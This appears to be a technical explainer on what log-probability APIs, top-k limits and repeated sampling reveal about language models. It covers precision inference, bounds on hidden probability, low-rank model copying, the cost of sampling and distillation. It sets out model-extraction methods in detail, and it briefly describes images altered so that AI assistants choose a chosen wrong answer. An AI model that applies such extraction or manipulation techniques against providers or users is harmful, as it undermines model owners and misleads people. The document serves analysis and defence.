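The available options can also depend on how a customer connects. Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that this interface didn't support them yet. Chauvin and colleagues found that on 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This makes short queries more expensive, but there is no evidence that OpenAI meant it as a defence.

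### What a short list still reveals

Even five to 20 log-probabilities can be enough to detect a small change in a model. Chauvin and colleagues averaged each token's log-probability over repeated requests and checked whether the averages had shifted. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. They then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method shows that a service has changed, but not what changed, and it doesn't reveal any weights.

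A short list of log-probabilities can also reveal how a provider runs its model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log-probabilities from a single request to infer the numerical format of the logits, such as whether each one uses 32, 16 or 8 bits.

A number format can represent only certain values, and the gaps between them widen as the values get larger. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. These gaps aren't directly visible in log-probabilities, because the software subtracts the same constant from every logit, usually with 32-bit precision. If the attacker adds the right constant back, all the resulting logits are values that the format can represent.

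Take a simple format that permits steps of 0.125 between 0.5 and 1, steps of 0.25 between 1 and 2, and steps of 0.5 between 2 and 4. A model with four tokens returns these log-probabilities:

| Reported log-probability | After adding 3.9404 | After adding 3.4404 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4404 | 3.5 | 3 |
| −1.6904 | 2.25 (not permitted) | 1.75 |
| −2.1904 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| −2.8154 | 1.125 (not permitted) | 0.625 |

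The first constant fails and the second works. Other constants might work too, but the attacker needs only one to conclude that the logits fit this format.

The search is quick because the attacker only has to try constants that put the first score on a permitted value, and a 16-bit format has at most 65,536 such values. The attacker starts with the coarsest format and moves to a finer one if no constant works. A false match is unlikely with 20 scores, because an unrelated number between 1 and 2 has about a 1 in 400 chance of lying within 0.00001 of a BF16 value. Five scores would often be enough, and the attacker can repeat the test with other prompts.

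Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, but they had no independent way to check this. The method is least reliable for very coarse formats. In a test on a small open model, it mistook one 8-bit format for another in 11% of cases. It also detects only the format of the logits, which can differ from the format of the stored weights. The result is more useful for noticing that a provider has switched to lower-precision arithmetic than for copying the model.

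Rounding hides the number format once the rounding error is about as large as the gaps between the values it can represent. Rounding to two decimals can change each score by up to 0.005. No number between 1 and 2 is more than 0.0039 from a BF16 value, so for logits of that size every constant would seem to work. Two decimals would not hide the wider gaps between 16 and 32, but one decimal would, because many wrong constants would fit by chance. The gaps in 8-bit formats are 16 or 32 times as wide as in BF16, so they would often remain visible even with one decimal. Random noise would have a similar effect to rounding if it were also about as large as the gaps.

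## How much of a token distribution does a top-k limit hide?

Suppose a language model's API returns the five highest log-probabilities, and users can't influence which tokens are included. An attacker who wants the full distribution has to guess the rest. The maximum error in that guess depends on whether the API also reveals the hidden tokens' total probability.

Most APIs reveal the total probability of the hidden tokens because they return log-probabilities that the softmax has normalized over the whole vocabulary. Suppose an API returns the five most likely tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.02. These add up to 0.93, so the other 99,995 tokens share 0.07. The distributions that fit these five values differ only in how they divide that 0.07. The total variation distance between any two of them (the largest difference in the probability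 they assign to any event) is therefore at most 0.07.

Two distributions that match the same top-k list can differ by the full 0.07. No hidden token can have a probability above 0.02, because it would then be on the list, but one distribution could divide the 0.07 among four hidden tokens and another could divide it among four different ones. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, proved that the largest possible distance equals the hidden probability whenever the vocabulary has enough hidden tokens for two such separate groups, as it nearly always does.

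Rounding makes the hidden share uncertain. If the API rounded the five probabilities to two decimals, each could be off by up to 0.005, and the hidden tokens' total probability could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.095.

Even if the hidden tokens have a small total probability, that only loosely constrains their individual logits. A token outside the list might have a probability of 0.02 or of one in a trillion. The difference barely affects the text the model writes, but it matters for attacks that do arithmetic on logits, such as the one on the last layer.

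### Scores without a total

Nie and colleagues mainly studied a harder case for the attacker, in which the API returns logits for the top K tokens, or log-probabilities shifted by an unknown constant. The attacker can compare the shown tokens with one another but doesn't know their total probability. The largest total variation distance between two distributions that fit such an answer is

U_K = (V − K) · e^τ / (Z_A + (V − K) · e^τ)

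V is the size of the vocabulary, K is the number of tokens shown, τ is the lowest logit shown, and Z_A is the sum of the exponentials of the shown logits. No hidden logit can be above τ, so the hidden tokens add at most (V − K) · e^τ to Z_A in the softmax's denominator.

The formula also works for the fox photograph, with four classes in place of a vocabulary. If the API returns only the logits for fox and dog, their exponentials are 18.320 and 7.106, so Z_A is 25.426. Cat and horse can each add between 0 and 7.106. The two extremes are:

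| | Fox | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden logits as low as possible | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden logits as high as possible | 0.462 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| True scores | 0.623 | 0.242 | 0.101 | 0.034 |

The probability that the answer is cat or horse is 0 in the first row and 0.359 in the second, so the distance between the two rows is 0.359. The formula gives the same number, 14.212 / 39.638. With normalized scores, the attacker would know that cat and horse have a combined probability of 0.135.

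No other pair is further apart. Suppose the hidden tokens have total probability t in one distribution and a smaller total, s, in another. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. The shown tokens keep the same proportions in both distributions, so they contribute t − s to that sum. The hidden tokens contribute at most t + s, which happens when no hidden token has positive probability in both distributions. The distance is therefore at most half of (t − s) + (t + s), which is t, and t can't exceed U_K.

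Nie and colleagues also asked how accurate a single guess can be. They measured its error by KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over tokens drawn from the true distribution, where p is a token's true probability and q is the guessed one. In the fox example, a guess that gives cat and horse no probability has a KL divergence of zero in the first extreme and infinity in the second. Reserving 13.9% for them gives 0.15 in both extremes, and no guess can keep the larger of the two errors below that. The worst-case error over all possible distributions is at least 0.15 and may be higher, because distributions between the extremes can be harder to guess.

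### Measurements on real models

Nie and colleagues calculated these limits for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, after training it further on school maths problems. The table gives averages over 3,200 positions.

| Tokens shown (K) | U_K | Lower bound on worst-case KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.626 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.538 |
| 50 | 0.858 | 0.484 |
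| 100 | 0.809 | 0.437 |

For Llama-3.2-1B, U_K was 0.942 with 20 tokens shown, but the total probability Qwen3 actually assigned to tokens outside its top 20 averaged only 0.176.

The 0.176 is the share of the model's choices that fall outside the list, while the 0.908 is the distance between the two most extreme distributions that the attacker can't rule out without knowing the total. One of those extremes gives all 151,916 hidden tokens the same logit as the 20th token. With so many hidden tokens, U_K drops below 0.5 only when the 20th token has less than about 1/150,000 of the shown tokens' combined probability. In the five-token example, U_K would be 0.9995, although the hidden tokens have a combined probability of only 0.07.

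Real distributions are far from that extreme. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) reports that the sorted logits of ten open models fall roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their rank, with slopes between 1.4 and 1.7. At a slope of 1.6, the 1,000th token would be about 500 times less likely than the 20th.

An attacker could use this pattern to estimate a missing total. Narashiman and colleagues kept the top logits and fitted a line to them to estimate the rest. The average total variation distance from the true distribution was 0.07 with 100 exact logits and 0.03 with 500. But they compared the distributions rank by rank. The line gives a probability for the 1,000th most likely token without identifying that token, so an attacker who had to match probabilities to tokens would do worse. They also didn't test lists as short as 20.

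The smaller number applies to most real APIs. OpenAI and vLLM, a program that many companies use to run open models, both return normalized log-probabilities. According to an answer in the forum thread *How to get probs directly*, vLLM calculates them from all the raw logits, before it applies temperature or any top-k limit on sampling. A provider could create the harder case by rescaling the probabilities it shows so that they add up to 1, but honest users would then no longer see how confident the model was.

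The KL bound also describes a worst case that a real attacker may not face. Nie and colleagues trained students that started from the same base model as the target. One student, trained with a method that used the order of the shown tokens and the ceiling on the hidden ones, reached a KL divergence of 0.36 with ten tokens shown, well below the 0.626 in the table. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a method that guarantees a smaller error for every distribution that fits the answers. They tested separately whether the student learned to solve the maths problems, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

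### Using the base model

Many companies build their models by fine-tuning a public model, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker who knows the public model can assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than some amount ρ. Each hidden token's logit is then at most τ or its logit in the public model plus ρ, whichever is lower.

Suppose the base model gave cat a logit of 1.2 and horse −0.5, and the attacker sets ρ to 1. The ceiling for cat stays at 1.961, because 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 is higher, but the ceiling for horse drops to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The two can now add at most 7.106 + 1.649 to the denominator, so the largest distance falls from 0.359 to 0.256.

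On Qwen3 with 20 tokens shown, this assumption reduced the average from 0.908 to 0.492 for ρ = 1, 0.573 for ρ = 2 and 0.752 for ρ = 5. However, the attacker can compare the two models only on the shown tokens, so they can't check whether the assumption holds for the hidden ones. Nie and colleagues had the full logits and found that it was often wrong. The largest increase at the median position was 4.25, so a ρ of 1 or 2 failed at more than half of the positions, and a ρ of 5 still failed at 21%. They therefore used the original 0.908 for this model, though milder fine-tuning might satisfy the assumption.

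With normalized log-probabilities, the attacker already knows the hidden total. The base model would then help only with guessing how to divide it.

### Linking one position to another

These limits all treat each position in a text separately. Nie and colleagues proved that if the attacker chooses the queries in advance and nothing links the positions, extra queries don't reduce the average uncertainty. But in a real model the same weights produce every answer, so the probabilities the API returns at one position can reveal some of those it withholds elsewhere.

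The five-token model from the last-layer attack, which has a hidden dimension of two, is a simple example. Here the API returns the top three logits for three of the prompts.

| Prompt | Fox | Dog | Cat | Horse | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | hidden | 2 | hidden |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | hidden | hidden |
| D | 8 | 7 | hidden | 3 | hidden |

B's answer alone shows only that the logit for horse is at most 2. But with two dimensions, B's logits must be a combination of A's and D's. The values for fox and dog fit only one combination, D minus A, so the hidden logit for horse must be 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct.

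A top-20 list is too short for this to work on a real model. Qwen3-0.6B has a hidden dimension of 1,024, so each new prompt adds 1,024 unknowns and only about 20 equations. The last layer rules out many of the distributions that U_K allows. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* proves that a given last layer can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orderings of the vocabulary, and that this fraction shrinks faster than exponentially as the hidden dimension grows. But the attacker still can't tell which of the remaining distributions is right.

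An attacker can collect more scores that depend on a prompt by appending different continuations to it. With 1,000 continuations, a top-20 API returns 20,000 such scores. To use them, the attacker needs some way to relate the scores after one continuation to those after another.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty found that a model's log-probabilities after some prompts can be approximated by combining those after other prompts. Their table had a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry was that token's log-probability after the prompt and the continuation, minus the average over the vocabulary. For OLMo-7b, an open model, they used about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. A table of much lower rank (one whose rows are all combinations of a few rows) approximated the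 real one well, and the approximation error followed the same pattern in smaller and larger tables. They saw similar structure in Llama, Gemma and Mamba models. The small hidden dimension doesn't explain this, because it limits only the scores for the very next token.

They then used the structure to generate text. They expressed a target prompt's row as a weighted combination of other prompts' rows. To choose each new token, they appended the text generated so far to each of the other prompts, queried the model and combined the resulting logits with the same weights. This produced coherent continuations even when the other prompts were random strings of tokens. Finding the weights still required queries that contained the target prompt, although the researchers expected that another model could supply the weights.

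In these experiments, the researchers picked 50 tokens for each continuation and recorded their scores after every prompt. A top-k API would return different tokens after different prompts, leaving gaps in the table of scores wherever a token's score was too low to make the top k. The experiments therefore don't show that the same method works through a top-k API.

### What the learning algorithm needs

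Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, used this structure to design an algorithm that copies a model's distribution over whole texts. Its main steps are:

1. Choose reference prompts of each length and a set of continuations on which to compare them.
2. Sample texts from the target, and express the scores after each partial text as a combination of the reference prompts' scores.
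3. Test whether the combinations also predict the scores for other continuations.
4. If a prediction fails, add that continuation to the set and start again.

If the table has rank d, each failure adds a direction that the earlier continuations did not cover, so each position can have at most d failures, up to logarithmic factors. The running time and number of queries grow polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length. Once built, the copy generates text without further access to the target.

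The algorithm needs the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary after any text the attacker chooses, with only a small error in each. A top-k list doesn't meet this requirement, even if the tokens it leaves out have little total probability. Sampled text alone isn't enough for an efficient general method either, because even rank-two models can encode a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to learn from samples.

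Combining logits can magnify differences in the hidden part of a distribution. Suppose two models each have two tokens, with logits of 20 and 0 in the first model and 20 and 10 in the second. Both models choose the first token almost every time, and their distributions differ by less than 0.0001. If a combination multiplies the logits by 1/20, the second token's probability becomes 0.27 in the first model and 0.38 in the second. An attacker who had seen only the top token couldn't tell which probability was right.

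Even if an attacker can see every log-probability, the theorem doesn't yet cover real models. It requires the error of the low-rank approximation to fall as 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is a large constant. In tests on OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell as roughly 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy had a rank of 4,000 and produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

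## Can token probabilities be recovered by repeated sampling?

An attacker can estimate token probabilities even when an API returns only text, because the provider's software draws each token at random according to those probabilities. The attacker sends the same prompt many times, asks for one token each time and counts the answers. If "fox" comes back 62 times out of 100, its probability is likely close to 0.62. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, suggest this method for models such as Anthropic's Claude, whose API returns no log-probabilities.

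### How the error shrinks

If a token has probability p and the attacker draws n independent samples, the share of samples containing the token has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Dividing this by p gives the approximate error of the log-probability:

√((1 − p) / (np))

A token with probability p is expected to appear np times in n samples. For a rare token, the relative error in the estimate of p is about 1/√(np), so 100 appearances give an error of 0.1 and 10,000 give 0.01. Each further decimal place takes 100 times as many samples. Nazir notes that bisection is far quicker where an API accepts a logit bias.

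The first four rows of the table use probabilities from the earlier five-token list, and the last adds a rare token.

| True probability | Expected appearances in 1,000 samples | Error of the log-probability | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 600 | 0.026 | 6,700 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.063 | 40,000 |
| 0.08 | 80 | 0.107 | 115,000 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.221 | 490,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | Usually never appears | 100 million |

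A thousand samples give a fair estimate of the most likely tokens and almost no information about the rest of the vocabulary. Unlike a top-20 list, though, sampling can turn up any token. The attacker can also use the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of tokens that appeared exactly once by the number of samples. This approximates the combined probability of all the tokens that never appeared, but doesn't identify them.

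### Tokens that appear rarely or never

The standard error is misleading when a token has appeared only a few times. If it appears 3 times in 10,000 samples, the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.00004 to 0.00064, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.00006 to 0.00088. If the true probability were at the lower limit, the token would appear three or more times only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, the token would appear three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The limits differ by a factor of 14, so the attacker knows little more than the probability's order of magnitude.

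If a token never appears in n samples, the attacker can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/n. The estimated probability is zero, which has no logarithm, so any calculation with log-probabilities needs a substitute value.

For common answers, exact confidence intervals are useful after very few samples. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) altered the pictures in multiple-choice homework questions so that AI assistants would tend to pick a particular wrong answer. To measure how reliably this worked on each assistant, they asked each question 30 times. If the assistant gave the chosen wrong answer all 30 times, they could be 95% confident that it would do so at least 90% of the time. If it gave that answer 20 times, they could be equally confident of a rate of at least 50%.

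### What the samples cost

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini as $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 100-token prompt with a one-token answer costs $0.0000416. The times below assume a tenth of a second per answer and one request at a time.

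| Goal | Requests | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate p = 0.1 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence | 3,500 | $0.14 | 6 minutes |
| Estimate p = 0.0001 with a standard error of 10% | 1 million | $42 | 28 hours |
| Estimate the log-probability of a token with p = 0.001, with a standard error of 0.001 | 1 billion | $41,600 | 3 years |
| Read the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens | 1 | $0.00004 | 0.1 seconds |

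The last row requires an API that returns log-probabilities, as OpenAI's and DeepSeek's did in late 2025, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025). One request to such an API replaces thousands or millions if the token is among the top 20, but a rare token might not be. An API that returned many answers per request and charged for the prompt only once would reduce the cost of the million samples to a little over $1.60.

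Repeated sampling is too expensive for the attack on a language model's last layer. The $2 attack that recovered babbage's hidden dimension needed the logits of about 2,100 tokens for each of about 2,100 prompts. The attacker needs the same tokens for every prompt, so most of them will be very unlikely after any given prompt. Estimating the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million to within 0.005 would take 40 billion samples per prompt. For 2,100 prompts, that comes to about $3.5 billion at the GPT-4.1 mini prices, and many tokens are rarer than one in a million.

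### Detecting a copied model

Sampling is much more useful for statistical tests, which can combine rough estimates from many places. Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted to find out whether a company's service runs on a modified copy of someone else's open model. Language models give slightly higher probabilities to examples from late in their training than to earlier ones. If the service uses a copy, it should therefore give higher probabilities to the examples that the original model was trained on later. An independently trained model should show no such pattern, because developers shuffle their training data.

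To test this on a service that returns only text, the researchers took 3 million 16-token passages from the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model. They had the model continue each passage by one token and counted how often it produced the token that came next in the training data.

| Samples per passage | Rank correlation with the true log-probabilities | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
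| 4 | 0.85 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 0.92 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The correlations are Spearman rank correlations, which compare only the order of the estimates with the order of the true values, so a correlation of 0.92 doesn't mean that the estimates were accurate. With 16 samples, an estimate can take only 17 values, and most tokens with probabilities far below 1/16 get an estimate of zero. With one sample, the estimate is either 0 or 1. A score with only two possible values can't have a rank correlation above about 0.87 with values that are all different, so 0.71 is a good result.

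The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if the model were independent. Even one sample per passage gave a clear result, because the sampling errors are unrelated to the training order and largely cancel out over 3 million passages. Going from 4 samples to 16 didn't lower the p-value. A tester with a fixed budget would probably gain more from sampling new passages than from resampling old ones.

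Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test of this kind on GPT-4.1 mini would cost $179. This would pay for generating one token after each of 56 million prefixes of at most seven tokens.

### Identifying who wrote a text

Radvand and colleagues tested whether a particular model generated a text. Their method compares how improbable the text is under the model with the model's average uncertainty about the next token. In the sampled version, the tester estimates the model's distribution separately at every position in the text, so the errors average out less.

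The table shows the share of model-written texts that the test detected while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human texts. The texts were at most about 200 tokens long.

| Type of text | Model | 10 samples per token | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama 3 8B | 78% | 86% | 89% | 93% |
| News | GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B | 3% | 37% | 71% | 83% |
| News | Qwen 32B | 95% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
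| Wikipedia | Llama 3 8B | 2% | 22% | 50% | 87% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B | 0% | 9% | 47% | 48% |
| Wikipedia | Qwen 32B | 5% | 12% | 24% | 52% |
| Stories | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Stories | GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B | 25% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| Stories | Qwen 32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten samples were enough for stories by two of the models, but for Wikipedia passages by Llama 3 and Qwen, even 1,000 samples worked much less well than exact probabilities. Radvand and colleagues explain that human and model continuations of factual text are very similar, so small errors in the estimates matter more. Checking a 200-token text with 1,000 samples per token takes 200,000 requests, which cost about $11 at GPT-4.1 mini prices.

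They also proved that estimates from enough samples have error guarantees like those for exact probabilities, but the theorem's sample count is far higher than the number they used. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token text and a 5% chance that the estimates are too inaccurate, their formula gives at least 180 billion samples per token. That many samples are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments suggest that far fewer are enough.

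### Counting similar words

When samples are expensive, a tester can also learn something from near misses. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, tried to detect whether a text had been part of a model's training data. For each word in the text, they sampled the model's next word several times and gave partial credit for words with similar meanings. The credit is

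exp((c − 1) / τ)

where c is the similarity between the two words' embeddings (vectors that represent their meanings) and τ controls how quickly the credit falls. An exact match has c = 1 and gets full credit. Suppose the word is "fox", and ten samples contain "dog" six times and "fox" never. If the similarity is 0.6 and τ is 0.2, each "dog" earns 0.135, and the estimate is at least 0.08 instead of zero.

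This makes the estimate steadier but biased. A rare word with common synonyms gets a score far above its real probability, and the scores of all words can add up to more than 1. An attacker couldn't calculate logits from these scores.

The smoothing helped only when the researchers also put other texts in front of the one they were testing and measured how the estimates changed. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, smoothing raised the attack's average score on Pythia-6.9B from 79.0 to 85.3 when they used those texts, but lowered it from 61.0 to 58.7 when they didn't.

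Niu and colleagues limited costs on commercial models by drawing only ten samples per word in each of three contexts, for a total of 30 requests per word. Their attack scored 91.0 on GPT-5-Chat, 78.2 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 66.3 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The new method added little on GPT-5-Chat, where an earlier attack that counted exact matches scored 90.6.

Sampling can also replace exact probabilities for predicting how well a model will perform. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) based its predictions on a model's probability of answering "yes" to follow-up questions, and found that the share of "yes" answers in a limited number of samples worked about as well.

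### When the counts measure something else

These formulas assume that the samples come independently from the distribution the attacker wants to know. Temperature changes that distribution. At a temperature of 2, the sample frequencies for the fox photograph would approach 0.443, 0.276, 0.178 and 0.103. An attacker who knows the temperature can square these numbers and divide each square by the sum of the squares to recover 0.623, 0.242, 0.101 and 0.034. If the provider keeps the temperature secret, the attacker still learns which token is most likely, but all the logit differences are wrong by the same unknown factor.

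An attacker who can choose the temperature, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow, can raise it to see rare tokens more often. Suppose a temperature of 2 raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.005. Converting back to the original temperature doubles the error of the log-probability, but a 10% error still takes only about 80,000 samples instead of a million. For "horse", whose probability rises only from 0.034 to 0.103, the higher temperature would slightly increase the number of samples needed.

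A top_p limit removes the tail completely. With top_p at 0.9, the software would keep fox, dog and cat, whose probabilities add up to 0.966, and never choose horse. The share for fox would rise to 0.645. However many samples someone drew, they could not work out the probability of horse, or tell whether the software had excluded it or it was just very rare.

Reasoning models write a different chain of reasoning before each answer, so the sample counts give an average over many distributions, one for each chain. That average would suit Braun and colleagues, who only need to know how often an assistant gives an answer. It is much less useful for studying the last layer, because the logarithms of averaged probabilities need not lie in the model's small subspace. Reasoning also makes each sample more expensive. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning each time, a million samples at GPT-4.1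 mini's prices would cost about $840 instead of $42.

The attacker may not be able to tell which tokens the model chose, because different token sequences can produce the same text. "Foxes" could be a single token or "fox" followed by "es". *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this problem when checking how many tokens a provider should charge for. An attacker could tell the two apart by limiting the answer to one token, but not if the API sets a minimum answer length. Niu and colleagues avoided the issue by counting words. On commercial models, they also had to use a prompt that asked for the next word, so they measured how the model responds to that request rather than how it would naturally continue the text.

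If the provider caches complete answers and returns the same one whenever a prompt is repeated, further samples add no information to the first. A cache that stores only the model's processing of the prompt doesn't cause this problem, because the software still draws a new token each time.

Finally, the model may change while the attacker is sampling. Braun and colleagues repeat their measurements whenever the model version, prompt or sampling settings change. A change is unlikely during a few thousand samples, which take minutes, but a hundred million sent one at a time would take almost four months, long enough for a provider to update the model.

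## How much do log-probabilities add to distillation beyond sampled text?

Estimating the probability of one rare token can take millions of samples, but an attacker who wants a model's capabilities can skip this and train a student directly on the model's text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two methods. In text-based distillation, the student learns only from the teacher's written answers. In logit-based distillation, it also learns from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position in those answers. Google and OpenAI already offer customers text-based distillation as a service.

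When the teacher has written the text, training on the text alone and training on the teacher's log-probabilities change the student in the same way on average. Log-probabilities remove noise from the training, so the student needs less text.

### The same average with less noise

Suppose a teacher has written "The animal in the photograph is a" and gives "fox" a probability of 0.6 as the next token, "dog" 0.3 and "cat" 0.1. The student gives these tokens 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the attacker has the teacher's probabilities, the slope of the training loss with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, as it was for classifiers. An attacker with only the text sees one token and trains the student as if the teacher had given that token a probability of 1.

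| What the attacker sees | How often | Slope for fox | Slope for dog | Slope for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | Always | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| The text "fox" | 60% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| The text "dog" | 30% | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| The text "cat" | 10% | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Average over the three texts | – | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The slope for token i is qᵢ − 1 if the teacher wrote that token and qᵢ if it wrote another, where qᵢ is the student's probability for token i. The teacher writes token i with probability pᵢ, so the average slope is qᵢ − pᵢ, the same as with the full distribution. The student's logits depend on its weights and the text so far, not on which token comes next, so the average slope for each weight is also the same as with the full distribution.

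If a classifier's API returns only a hard label, repeating a query doesn't reveal the scores, because the API returns "fox" every time, even if the fox score is only 0.6. A language model that gives "dog" a 30% probability writes "dog" in about 30% of its samples, so its second choice also appears in the text. This holds only if the service samples from the distribution that the attacker wants to copy. At a temperature of 0, the model would write "fox" every time, and its text would reveal no more about the probabilities than a hard label does.

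In this example, the variances of the three slopes add up to p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) = 0.54, so a single token typically gives slopes that are off by about 0.73 in total length, while the correct slopes have a length of 0.24. An average of nine samples has a typical error as large as the correct slopes, and reducing the error to a tenth of that takes 900 samples. The samples can come from different prompts, because the student uses the same weights at every position and errors from different positions partly cancel.

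At a position where the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.99, the variance is only about 0.02, and the student can learn nearly as much from the text as from matching probabilities. Log-probabilities therefore help most when the teacher spreads probability over several tokens or the attacker has little text. A student that repeatedly trains on a small set of answers may also memorize tokens that were sampled by chance, such as an occasional "cat", and training on the full distribution makes this less likely.

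Someone with the teacher's complete logits can also train a student to match the differences between logits instead of matching probabilities. In *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that only 0.0023% of the token probabilities in a sample from a GPT-2 model were above 0.01, or about one token per position. Matching probabilities teaches the student very little about the other tokens. Students trained on logit differences consistently did better than ones trained to match probabilities. Matching logit differences involves comparing tokens across the whole vocabulary, though, and APIs return log-probabilities for at most a short list of tokens.

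### Training on a short list

An attacker might treat a top-k list as the whole distribution and set every hidden probability to zero. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, showed that this biases the student. The slope for each shown token becomes

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) · qᵢ − pᵢ

and for hidden tokens the last term is zero. Suppose the API shows only "fox" and "dog", and the student already has the correct probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The slopes are then −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09 instead of zero. Training moves the student away from the correct values until it reaches 0.667, 0.333 and 0. More text doesn't help, because the error is the same every time.

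Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect by training a student model with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, using a teacher ten times as large. In the table, loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the student assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training target | Tokens per position | Loss | Calibration error |
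|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, no teacher | 1 | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top-k | 5 | 2.96 | 7.7% |
| Top-k | 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top-k | 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
| Top-k | 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Top-k, with the missing probability given to the next token in the text | 20 | 2.76 | 2.3% |
| Random samples from the teacher | 12 | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | All | 2.75 | 0.7% |

With 12 or 25 tokens per position, the naive method did worse than training without a teacher, so it would probably also do worse with the 20 tokens a typical API returns. Assigning the missing probability to the token that actually came next fixed most of the problem.

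The researchers' own method draws tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and uses each token's share of the draws as its target. Any token can appear, so the targets are correct on average. With 12 distinct tokens per position, the angle between the method's gradient and the full distribution's was 4 degrees, compared with 58 degrees when using the 12 most likely tokens and 30 degrees when using the 300 most likely.

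The method also worked in a larger test, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 100 billion tokens of text. Training on random samples gave a loss of 2.35, close to the 2.34 from the full distribution. Training on the top 12 gave 2.50, again worse than the 2.37 from text without a teacher.

Anshumann and colleagues developed this method for companies that distil their own models and can't store every probability. Its targets are counts of sampled tokens, so an attacker could collect them from a text-only API by repeated sampling. An attacker with a top-k list needs fewer requests, because they can use the exact probabilities of the listed tokens and count a hidden token only when the teacher writes it. In the three-token example, this keeps the average slopes correct and reduces their total variance from 0.54 to 0.09.

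These experiments show what a teacher's probabilities add to human-written text. The probabilities might add less to the teacher's own text, since that text already reflects them. When the researchers trained the small student on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, its loss was 2.48 with or without the teacher, but the teacher still raised its average score on other language tests from 45.0 to 46.2. This fits the idea that log-probabilities mostly reduce the amount of text a student needs, though they had some benefit that the loss didn't reflect.

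### Scoring text that the student wrote

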